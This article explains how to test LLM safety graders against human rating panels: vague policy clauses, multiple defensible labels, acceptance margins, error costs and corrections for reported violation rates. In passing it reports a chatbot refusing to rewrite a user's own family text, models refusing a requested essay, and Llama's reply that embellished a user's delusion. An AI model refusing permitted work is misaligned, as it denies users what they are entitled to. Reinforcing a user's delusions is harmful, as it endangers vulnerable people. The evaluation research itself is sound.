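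The majority label is usually a better standard than the split of votes when a panel has applied a written policy and the grader's verdict leads to an action. The company has to either delete a post or leave it up, and a three-to-two vote may only mean that two panelists misread a rule. In that case, scoring the grader on how well it reproduces the split would reward it for predicting their mistakes.

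The full spread of ratings is better than a majority vote when the labels are meant to represent what different people think, because voting can erase a view that 40% of users hold. Five raters per item are enough to compare average spreads over hundreds of items, but not to measure opinion on a single item. If three of five people flag a post, the share of all similar people who would flag it could be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

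## When written criteria are too vague for stable agreement

If a video platform bans "gratuitous" injury without explaining the word, careful panelists will keep disagreeing about the same clips. A tester who blames the panel will spend money on recruitment and training that barely improve agreement. The tester first has to find out whether the low agreement comes from the panelists or from the policy's wording.

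### Signs of a vague clause

Careless or badly trained raters usually improve with practice, contradict their own earlier labels, and make mistakes on clauses throughout the policy. When a clause is vague, trained raters still disagree after the practice round, but each mostly repeats their own earlier labels, and their disagreements are concentrated on that clause.

| Clause | Two panelists agree | Panelists match their own earlier label |
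|---|---|---|
| Visible use of illegal drugs | 94% | 95% |
| Gratuitous injury | 64% | 91% |
| Threats made in slang | 66% | 68% |

The panelists agree on how to apply the clause on drugs, but they often disagree about gratuitous injury. Lapses of attention can't explain most of that disagreement, because each panelist's labels match their own earlier labels far more often than they match the other panelists' labels.

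The tester can then check how often each pair of panelists agrees. For example, two panelists might call any close-up of a wound gratuitous, while the other three ask whether the story needs it. If panelists with the same reading agree on 92% of clips and panelists with different readings agree on 45%, the average over all ten pairs is 64%. Two stable groups like these usually mean that the clause can be read in two ways. If one person caused most of the disagreements, retraining that person would be an easier first step.

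The clause on slang is harder to diagnose because panelists are unsure of their own answers and may change them from one week to the next. They may not know the slang, in which case a glossary would help more than a new rule, or they may find both labels reasonable. Asking them what the speaker meant helps distinguish the two cases. If they agree on the meaning but still hesitate over the label, the clause is probably vague.

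Someone outside the panel should assign the clips to clauses before labelling starts. If the tester groups them afterwards by the clause that panelists cited, clips in which nobody saw a problem drop out, and agreement looks too low for every clause. With forty repeats per person spread over ten clauses, a panel of five produces 20 repeats per clause, and 18 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. It therefore makes sense to collect extra repeats for clauses that may be too vague.

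Panelists can agree on a vague clause after training because their trainer told them how to read it. A trainer who explains that "gratuitous" means "longer than the story needs" adds a rule that isn't in the policy and that the LLM grader never receives. To check for this, two trainers can each train a small panel separately. If panelists agree within each panel but the two panels disagree with each other, the trainers are supplying the meaning.

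### "Reasonable adults" and "themes"

Australia's film law uses deliberately open wording when it requires the Classification Board to consider standards "generally accepted by reasonable adults". A survey could help establish what people generally accept, since that is partly a question of fact. But which adults count as reasonable is not a factual question, and the phrase gives no guidance on what to do when reasonable adults disagree.

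Lawmakers may have good reasons for writing this way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that open wording helps lawmakers with different views agree on a text and leaves room for circumstances to change. It adds that courts, agencies and precedent limit how freely the text can be interpreted. Australia has one board that discusses its cases and another that hears appeals. A company that pastes the same phrase into a grader's prompt gets the open wording without those limits.

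"Themes" is the least concrete of the six elements that the Board assesses. Violence, nudity and drug use can usually be seen or heard, whereas themes are what a film is about. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025), a review by outside researchers, proposed overhauling the element by removing genre labels such as science fiction and fantasy and dividing themes into four sub-elements: sexual violence, suicide, discrimination and scariness. People looking up a title would see a separate table for themes alongside the main one.

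The review also described the language of the guidelines as ambiguous and open to broad interpretation and possible bias. It drew on workshops, surveys and interviews with more than 35 stakeholder groups. These sources can show that people find the wording unclear, but measuring how often two classifiers using the guidelines would choose different ratings requires having them rate the same titles separately.

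The Classification Board replied in May 2026 that the existing standards were broadly fit for purpose. It rejected the separate table for themes and pointed to its new, shorter list of consumer-advice terms. That list includes mental health, self-harm and scary scenes, and puts sexual and family violence under violence. The Board did support clearer definitions, particularly where the guidelines for films, games and publications define a term differently.

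The new terms should make consumer advice easier to check, because two people are more likely to agree that a film shows self-harm than that it has "mature themes". But the terms don't specify how strong a scene of self-harm must be for a film to be rated MA 15+ instead of M. Agreement on advice could therefore rise without any change in agreement on ratings.

The review also classifies sexual violence under themes, while the Board classifies it under violence. A grader that followed one scheme would disagree with a panel that followed the other on every film with such a scene, even if both took the scene equally seriously. A tester who finds a cluster of disagreements like this should compare the categories before looking for errors of judgement.

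### Vague criteria in AI safety

A study of chatbots and psychosis shows how much agreement can vary within one set of criteria. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users who show signs of delusions or hallucinations. Four chatbots each answered 16 messages with such signs. Two people judged the 64 replies separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Three LLM graders judged the same replies by majority vote.

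Kappa between the graders' vote and the settled human labels was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The question about professional help concerns one thing, and its text lists therapists, doctors, helplines and local authorities as professional help and excludes friends and support groups. The question about embellishing covers replies that encourage a delusion, expand on it or give advice in line with it, and each of those verbs needs interpretation.

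Reese and colleagues suggest that the low figure may come from the abstractness of the criterion, which is plausible but unproven. The two human raters reached a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but across all seven criteria combined. If they also reached 0.80 on embellishing, the wording was clear enough for people and the problem lay with the graders. The graders could hardly have done better if the raters themselves reached only 0.35. The raters' first labels on that criterion would help to separate these explanations. The sample is also small, so if chance agreement was around 50%, the 95% interval for the 0.34 runs from about 0.1 to 0.6.

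Longer policies give graders more to disagree about. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's model spec, a long document on how the company's models should behave. They generated several hundred thousand requests that each set two values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and giving a company's board an honest estimate. Then they gave the whole spec to three LLM graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them whether replies from OpenAI's models complied with it.

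Three graders judged 5,000 replies. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. These figures imply that the three did not all agree on about 42% of the replies. The requests were meant to be difficult, so the graders would presumably agree more often on ordinary conversations.

Some of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the replies and o3 flagged 36%. If strictness had been the only difference, the two would have disagreed on about 13% of replies, but they disagreed on 32%. Claude flagged about 23% that o3 did not, and o3 flagged about 10% that Claude did not, so moving one grader's threshold would not have made them agree.

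Zhang and colleagues read through disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the spec rather than from oversights. Their three examples call for different repairs:

- A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. For o3 this complied, because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude held that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. The owner has to decide whether an omission can count as inaccurate.
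- A user asked how a bank's loan-assessment algorithm works, and the chatbot gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted this, but o3 treated it as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. A definition of financial advice could settle the case.
- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini defended the refusal under a principle that allows polite pushback. Claude objected that the user was entitled to have their own text transformed. Both principles are in the spec, so it needs an order of priority, and clearer definitions of either one would not help.

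Vague clauses also make headline results depend on how the tester counts votes. Among the requests to which OpenAI's models responded most differently, all five models broke the spec in 9.7% of cases if a majority of graders had to flag each reply, and in 49.4% if one grader's flag was enough. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than these graders from 2025, but they still can't find an order of priority that the spec doesn't state.

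He et al. had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules separately. The rules were adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. For 20 of them, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one on wanting only what is good for humanity, at least one model dissented in more than 85%.

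The adaptation probably made the rules vaguer. Anthropic wrote its principles for comparing two replies, for example by which one more strongly supported freedom and equality. He et al. turned them into requirements for a single reply. People can often say which of two replies supports equality more, but it is much harder to tell whether a single reply, such as a pasta recipe, supports equality enough. Companies make the same change when they turn a general value into a pass-or-fail rule for a grader.

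### When graders agree on a vague clause

Agreement among LLM graders is weak evidence that a clause is clear, because the graders may all interpret an unclear clause in the same way. He and colleagues tested for such habits by running each model with no advice on how to read the rule, with an instruction to read it narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. For conversations where the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model had reached without advice.

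All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. On a rule about minimising existential risks for humanity, they leaned entirely that way. On a few others, including one against toxicity and racism, most models leaned towards the narrow reading. The same models reached the opposite verdict on the existential-risk rule when asked to read it narrowly, so a tester who saw only their agreement might wrongly conclude that the rule had one clear meaning.

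A shared habit like this is most dangerous when the policy's owner meant something else. If a company wants its rule on "harm" to cover only physical injury, but three graders all include hurt feelings, they will all wrongly judge merely unkind posts to be harmful.

The same procedure works for any clause that seems too vague, and it is more informative when the results are compared with the human panel's. Suppose the narrow and broad instructions produce opposite verdicts on 80 posts. If the panel splits about evenly on those posts but the graders, without either instruction, all flag 75 of them, the graders' agreement reflects a shared habit, and adding more graders will not show what the clause means.

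Human raters can share a bias too. The Australian review reported that classifiers often automatically treat sex scenes as higher impact when the participants are not a man and a woman. The Classification Board replied that it classifies all content consistently, whichever community it shows. Agreement among Board members could not settle this, because members with the same bias would agree with one another. A better test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in the sexes of the couple and show each version to different raters.

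### When two labels are both right

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses rating indeterminacy, where a policy leaves more than one label correct for an item. Most tests still force every rater to choose one label, so people and LLM graders may choose differently even when they find the same labels correct.

Suppose a forum bans posts that "encourage dangerous stunts", and a panel reviews 100 posts, labeling each "violating" or "allowed". The panel finds only one label reasonable for 80 of the posts and both labels reasonable for the other 20. When forced to choose, the panelists label those 20 "allowed".

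| Labels the panel finds reasonable | Posts | Panel's forced choice | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "allowed" | 60 | Allowed | Allows all 60 | Allows all 60 |
| Only "violation" | 20 | Violation | Flags 14, allows 6 | Flags 19, allows 1 |
| Either | 20 | Allowed | Allows all 20 | Flags all 20 |

Grader A scores 94% against the forced choices and Grader B scores 79%, so the company would buy A. But A missed six clear violations and B missed one. If the tester counts any label the panel finds reasonable as correct, A still scores 94% and B scores 99%.

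The remedy is to have raters mark every label they find reasonable, which the paper calls a response set. The tester can also collect response sets from the grader by giving it the same instruction and running it several times. For one of the stunt posts, all five panelists might mark "allowed" as reasonable and four of them might also mark "violation", which gives shares of 1.0 and 0.8. If Grader A's shares are 1.0 and 0.1, the sum of its squared differences from the panel is 0² + 0.7², or 0.49. If Grader B's are 0.7 and 0.9, the sum is 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.10. B is closer, even though its forced choice would have been "violation" and the panel's would have been "allowed". The measure the paper recommends is the average of these sums over all items. Unlike accepting any reasonable label as correct, it also tests whether the grader identifies items with two reasonable labels.

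Forced choices alone are not enough to recover response sets, the labels each rater considers reasonable. In a 4–1 vote for "allowed", the four may have thought no other label was possible, or they may have been willing to accept either. The paper proves that this information is lost unless the instructions settle which label to give when several are reasonable.

A tester who already has thousands of forced labels can partly correct them by asking raters of a small sample for both a forced choice and every label they find reasonable. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose "allowed" when forced, and 21 of those 70 also mark "violation" as reasonable. Adding those 21 to the 30 who chose "violation" means that 51% find "violation" reasonable, compared with 30% based on forced choices alone. A company that removes posts when at least half of raters find "violation" reasonable would therefore reach a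 different decision. However, the true share of "allowed" raters who also find "violation" reasonable could be from about 21% to 42%, so a result this close to the threshold would need more ratings.

The paper tested the idea on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity or the fluency of summaries, with commercial LLMs as graders. Graders selected with forced-choice measures sometimes performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. A correction based on 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets.

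The human data in these experiments was partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often people had a second label in mind, basing the range on the LLMs, whose response sets they could observe. The results show that forced choice *can* select the wrong grader by a wide margin, but not how often it does with real panels. A tester can measure this for a particular policy by collecting both forced choices and response sets from a human panel on a hundred items.

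Response sets also have a weakness in enforcement, because the company may strongly prefer one of two labels that are both defensible under the text. A forum that wants to protect free expression might reject Grader B because it would remove 20 posts that a careful reader could allow. The forum should then add a rule that moderators leave a post up when both labels are reasonable. That rule makes "allowed" the one correct label for those 20 posts, so the forced-choice score is fair again.

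### Repairs and their costs

The best way to fix many vague clauses is to split them into questions about what is on the page or screen, as Kijkwijzer's questionnaire does. The embellishment criterion could become two questions. Does the reply state a detail about the supposed threat that the user did not mention? Does it recommend something that makes sense only if the belief is true? In the psychosis study, when one user described green shadows that wanted to steal the user's magical powers, Meta's Llama model suggested a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". For that reply, both answers are clearly yes.

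More questions take more of the panel's time, and someone has to decide how to combine the answers. Splitting a criterion can also leave gaps. A reply that praises the user for staying alert to the shadows adds no detail and recommends nothing, so it would pass both questions even though it encourages the delusion. The owner should try the new questions on old items that everyone considered violations and check whether any now pass.

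Defining a term is quicker and works well when the problem is a single word, as with the list of people who count as professional help. Borderline cases remain difficult, because every definition contains words that may need defining in turn, and a list goes out of date. Definitions also don't resolve a conflict between two clear rules. The owner then has to rank the rules and openly admit that one value will sometimes give way to another.

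Labelled examples help when people can recognise a violation more easily than they can describe it. The policy's owner labels a few borderline items, gives a reason for each and adds them to the policy, much as courts build up precedents. But readers may disagree about which new cases resemble an old one. OpenAI's spec includes an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Zhang and colleagues argue that, by analogy, OpenAI's models were wrong to refuse an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. Someone else could reply that a plan for a legal business need not contain anything false, whereas that essay would. To show whether the tobacco example covers the essay, the reason given with it would have to explain which feature mattered.

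For examples to help, the policy's owner also has to share its decisions with the people and systems that apply the policy. The Australian review suggested publishing a log of the questions and concerns behind contentious ratings. The Classification Board opposed publishing such details by default, because interested parties can generally get them on request. An outside company building a grader would probably find a public collection of borderline decisions, with the reasons for them, more useful than another page of definitions.

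The owner can also add instructions on how to read the rules. A study by He and colleagues tested 12 such instructions, which they based on principles that judges use to interpret statutes, on the five rules that had divided their models most. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. An instruction to read narrowly can make graders agree on the narrow reading even if the owner intended the broad one, so the owner has to choose an instruction that fits the intended meaning and give it to the panel as well.

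An "unclear" label lets raters report a problem that a forced choice would hide. The label needs a definition, such as "use this when both labels are reasonable under the policy", or some raters will use it whenever they are tired. The company also has to decide how to handle these items. The graders in Zhang and colleagues' study could answer "ambiguous", but the analysis counted that answer as a problem along with "non-compliant", so an unsure grader looked the same as a strict one. A grader that answers "unclear" to everything never gives a clear item the opposite label, so the tester should report how often the grader uses "unclear" as well as its errors on the remaining items.

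Sending unclear items to people is the most expensive fix at scale. If a platform handles a million posts a day and 1% are unclear, people have to review 10,000. At 25 judgements an hour, that takes 400 hours a day, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. Those reviewers will also disagree if they have only the same vague clause to work with. Human review is most useful when a senior reviewer turns recurring cases into new examples, so that fewer posts of the same kind need review the following month.

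### Whether precise rules measure the wrong thing

Critics can object that precise rules produce agreement by testing for something other than what the original criterion was meant to capture. A platform could replace "gratuitous injury" with "blood visible for more than five seconds". People timing the footage would agree on the label, but the rule would ban a surgical training video and allow a long, bloodless torture scene. The Classification Board raised a similar concern about relying only on research into measurable harm, which it said could reduce protection from very violent content.

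Even a sensible definition can have this effect. The referral criterion in the psychosis study counts local authorities as professional help. One test message came from a user who believed the police were behind a conspiracy to kill him. A reply that only told him to call the police would meet the criterion, and every rater could agree that it did, but it might not help him.

He and colleagues produced some of the clearest evidence for the objection when they had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement among interpreters. The interpreters were 12 versions of one model, each with a different reading instruction. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. The test used 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

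| Original requirement for a reply | Rewritten requirement | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 to 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Not infringe on them | 0.345 to 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 to 0.033 |

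An entropy of 0.413 corresponds to one dissenter among the twelve in every conversation, and 0.033 to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations and none in the rest. Consistency improved greatly, but the rule on torture now requires only that a reply not condone torture, rather than oppose it. A pasta recipe clearly meets the new requirement, even though it does nothing to oppose torture. Disagreement probably fell because almost every ordinary reply now passes. Most of the seven people who checked the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning, although He and colleagues themselves discuss the difference between opposing torture and merely not condoning it.

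The rewritten rule on threats to humanity isn't obviously clearer to a human reader. It is still hard to say whether a pasta recipe prioritises reducing global risks. The near-unanimity may only mean that this model gives the same answer to almost every conversation under the new wording. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule will mean what its author intended.

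These examples show that agreement alone is a poor target, but not that vague rules are more accurate. If two panelists agree on only 64% of clips, their average accuracy can't exceed 82%, however sensible the clause is. A precise rule that gives the intended answer 90% of the time would be better, even if it gives absurd results in some edge cases. Its errors are also easier to correct, because the owner can see that the surgical video breaks the five-second rule and add an exception. Under the vague clause, one moderator removes the video, another allows it, and the inconsistency may go unnoticed.

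The tester can settle the argument for a given clause by measuring both things. Before anyone rewrites the clause, the policy's owner labels 200 items according to its purpose. The person who rewrites it must not see these items. Separate panels then apply the old wording and each new version. The results might look like this.

| Wording | Panelists agree with each other | Panelists match the owner |
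|---|---|---|
| "Gratuitous injury" | 64% | 75% |
| "Close-up injury that lasts longer than the story needs, except in medical or news footage" | 85% | 86% |
| "Blood visible for more than five seconds" | 97% | 68% |

The objection is right about the five-second rule, which has the highest agreement but the lowest accuracy. The middle version improves both figures while leaving some room for judgement. Two members of the owner's team should label the items separately. If they match on only 65%, the company hasn't yet decided what it wants to ban, and rewriting the rule won't help until it does.

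Precise rules are also easier to evade. Once users know about a five-second limit, some will post clips of four and a half seconds. A company can also keep a broad clause for deliberate evasion, but it should send cases under that clause to people and report agreement on them separately. A grader's good results on the precise rules are weak evidence of how it would apply the broad one.

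## Deciding whether the grader is good enough, and keeping it so

A company that sees a grader's results before setting a standard can usually find one that the grader meets. In Australia's 2018 audit of the Netflix tool, the success rate for the same 66 decisions ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on what counted as an error. The tester and the policy's owner should therefore agree on a numerical acceptance rule before running the grader on the test items.

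### Setting the limits

The rule can build on the held-out-human comparison by setting a margin, which is the most that the grader's agreement with panelists may fall below the panelists' agreement with one another. The grader passes only if the whole confidence interval for this shortfall is below the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small enough test will produce that result even for a poor grader.

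Huang and colleagues, for example, concluded that their grader was about as consistent with people as people were with one another, because the two kappas were within 0.05. Their percentages allow a stricter check. Two people agreed on 80 of 90 answers. On the other 10, the grader had to agree with exactly one of them, since there were only two labels. It agreed with them 156 times out of a possible 180, so it matched both people on 73 answers and neither on 7. The grader's agreement with people was 2.2 percentage points lower than their agreement with each other, with a 95% interval from 8.9 points worse to 4.5 points better. It would pass with a margin of 10 points but fail with a margin of 5. For an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5, the test would need about 330 items if the grader were really as good as a panelist, and about 1,100 if it were really 2.2 points worse.

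A tester can derive the margin from variation within the panel. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) multiplies the variation in Krippendorff's alpha between groups of annotators by a fraction such as 0.5. With that fraction, two groups with alphas of 0.70 and 0.62 give a margin of 0.04. This ties the margin to differences that people already tolerate, but a careless panel whose groups differ widely will produce a wide margin, so the rule should also set a maximum. The same paper uses an equivalence test, which rejects a grader that raises or lowers agreement too much. Omar and colleagues prefer a non-inferiority test because a grader may raise agreement by following the panel's shared view more reliably than a typical panelist does.

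Studies that use the alternative annotator test have made different allowances for the grader's lower cost. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, made none, and its combined LLM grader still beat all three experts on 50 answers. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) allowed 0.1, and its grader beat two of three graduate students. It chose 0.1 on the grounds that comparing an answer with a supplied correct one takes little expertise, but most safety policies are harder to apply than an answer key.

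The rule also needs separate limits for missed violations and false alarms. Suppose a forum requires the whole confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%. A grader that catches 45 of 50 violations fails because its interval starts at 79%, while one that catches 90 of 100 passes because its interval starts at 83%.

Setting a minimum score for each clause stops good results on common violations from hiding failures on rare ones. If 90 of the 100 violations are insults and 10 are death threats, a grader that catches every insult and no threats has a sensitivity of 90%. But clause results usually come from few items. A grader that catches all 20 test violations of a clause could still miss one in seven in use. Strict minimums on many clauses also fail good graders by chance, since a grader with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent minimums meets all ten only 35% of the time.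 It makes sense to reserve strict minimums for the clauses where a miss does the most harm, and to collect extra items for those.

If the grader fails and its developers change the prompt, they need new test items for the next attempt.

### What the errors cost

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two real safety graders tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The kappas and costs below follow from the paper's counts, with a false alarm costing one unit.

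| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Cost if a miss costs 1 unit | 153 | 105 |
| Cost if a miss costs 20 units | 533 | 789 |

The two graders have about the same kappa, with B's slightly higher. B is much better if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but A is much better if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. They are equally good if a miss is four times as bad.

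The break-even point also depends on how common violations are. If only 1% of responses were violations and the graders' error rates stayed the same, A would avoid about two misses per 1,000 responses but raise 69 more false alarms. A would then be the better choice only if a miss were at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Before the test, the owner has to estimate, at least roughly, how bad each kind of error is and apply those estimates to the expected traffic.

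Collot and colleagues recommend A for comparing AI models. The difference a grader measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks graders in the same order as J. In Collot and colleagues' simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three graders 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1.

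A larger J doesn't always make a comparison more sensitive, though. Grader A's extra false alarms add noise, which cancels nearly all of A's advantage at this violation rate. To detect a small difference between models, the two graders would need the same number of responses to within about 2%.

### Correcting a reported violation rate

Many safety reports give the share of a model's responses that a grader flagged. That share mixes violations the grader caught with permitted responses it flagged by mistake:

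flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders.

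Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 8% of Model X's responses and 5% of Model Y's. The corrected rates are 6.5% for Model X (0.05/0.77) and 2.6% for Model Y (0.02/0.77).

| Per 1,000 responses | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Violations caught | 52 | 21 |
| False alarms | 28 | 29 |
| Violations missed | 13 | 5 |
| True violations | 65 | 26 |

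Correcting the rates widens the gap between the models from 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points. X breaks the policy 2.5 times as often as Y, compared with 1.6 times in the raw figures. More than half of Y's flags are false alarms. With this grader, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 13% of responses are violations and too low when more are. A flagged rate below 3% would give a negative corrected rate, which usually means the specificity estimate is slightly off or the grader performs differently on these responses.

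The corrected rate is an estimate of what the panel would have found, including the panel's own mistakes. It is also less certain than it looks, because the tester has only estimated sensitivity and specificity. A simple standard error is

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1),

where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* responses, *t* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ violations and *c* is the specificity measured on *m*₀ permitted responses. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable in small samples.

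If Model X gave 10,000 responses, and people had labelled 100 violations and 400 permitted responses to measure the grader's errors, the 95% interval for X's corrected violation rate runs from 4.2% to 8.7%. The interval for the raw rate, 7.5% to 8.5%, is much narrower and doesn't contain the corrected rate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so the tester should use most extra labels on permitted responses. Lee and colleagues give a formula for dividing the labels, which here gives about 4.5 permitted responses for each violation. They start from a pilot with as few as 10 items of each kind, which is too few for a grader like this one because it would make no false alarms on 10 permitted responses about three times out of four.

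Correcting the grader can also be a poor use of human labels. If people labelled 500 random responses from Model X, the margin of error would be 2.2 percentage points, the same as for the corrected rate. The correction would need more labels than that, because finding 100 violations by random sampling would take about 1,500. Lee and colleagues work out when correction beats human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the best case, where half the responses are violations. At a violation rate of 6.5%, both must exceed about 95%. None of the seven graders the researchers tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval.

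Correction is more attractive when the same labels can be reused for many comparisons. If Y also gave 10,000 responses, the gap between X and Y has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 4.9 points. The interval is this narrow because an error in the specificity estimate moves both corrected rates by the same amount and so cancels out of the gap. But this precision depends on the grader making each kind of error equally often on both models.

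### When error rates differ between models

Suppose the grader's specificity is really 0.95 for Model X, which often quotes harmful text to criticise it, and 0.99 for Model Y. The corrected rates are then 4.0% for X and 5.1% for Y. Y is now the worse model, although the grader flagged fewer of its responses and the average specificity is still 0.97.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a grader ranked two models in the wrong order on exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but raw scores from Mistral Large, the grader, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could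 barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

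When violations are rare, it is better to compare specificity than J. J also depends on sensitivity, which is measured on few violations, so its noise would hide the 0.04 gap in specificity between X and Y. Comparing specificity on about 300 permitted responses from each model would usually be enough to detect that gap.

### Prediction-powered inference

A tester who can label a random sample of each model's responses has another option. Prediction-powered inference starts from the violation rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it using the grader's labels on everything else:

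estimate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample).

Suppose people label 500 of Model X's responses and find violations in 6.0%. The grader flags 7.6% of the same 500 and 8.0% of all 10,000, so the sample probably has a slightly lower violation rate than the full set. In the original version, *w* is 1 and the estimate is 6.4%. A refinement, PPI++, chooses the *w* that gives the smallest margin of error. Here that is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 6.2%.

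| Method for Model X | Margin of error, 95% |
|---|---|
| 500 random human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Correction formula, 400 permitted responses and 100 violations | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, 500 random labels | 1.8 points |
| PPI++, 500 random labels | 1.6 points |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 940 human labels alone. If the grader is useless, PPI++ reduces the weight on its labels towards zero, leaving the human result. The correction formula, in the same situation, divides by a number close to zero and becomes very unstable. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable method overall. In the biology case it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

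The labelled sample has to come from the same model and period as the responses. Lee and colleagues show that the original method becomes biased if violations were more common in the labelled set than they are now. The correction formula avoids this bias as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions also assume that earlier labels did not influence which items people labelled next. A tester who keeps sending people the most suspicious responses needs a method designed for that.

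None of these methods removes the need for people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs when LLM ratings supplement them. It accepts replacing people where criteria are clear and mistakes matter little, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

### Monitoring and retesting

A grader that passed its test in March may be unreliable by June because users have started writing about something new. The company therefore needs people to label a new random sample of messages regularly, including both messages the grader flagged and messages it didn't.

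Suppose a grader flags 5,000 messages a week and passes 95,000, and 80% of the flagged messages and 2% of the passed ones are violations. People label 100 messages from each group every week. If violations among flagged messages fall to 65%, the company will probably notice within a week or two. If violations among passed messages rise to 4%, it will take about four weeks to notice, even though that rise would lower sensitivity from 68% to 51%. Most of the weekly labels should therefore go to passed messages.

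A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce two or three false alarms a year. A stricter limit, such as a change of three standard errors, avoids most of them. The company can also combine several weeks' labels to catch slow changes.

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Grader's model, prompt or settings | Run old and new versions on a fixed set and have people review every changed verdict |
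| Policy | Have the panel relabel items under the changed clauses, then test the grader on them |
| Users or content | Label a new random sample |
| Model that the grader evaluates | Measure the grader's errors on the new model's responses |

Reusing a fixed set takes little work because only the changed verdicts need attention. If a new version changes 60 of 1,000 verdicts, and the panel prefers the new verdict on 35 and the old one on 25, that is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least this uneven would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The set also needs new items occasionally, so that developers don't tune the grader to it.

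Policy changes can also make old reference labels wrong. When the BBFC revised its guidelines in May 2024, it changed how it treats violence, some drug misuse, and sex scenes at the border between 12 and 15. A test set labelled in 2023 would penalise a tool for following the new rules on films with this content.

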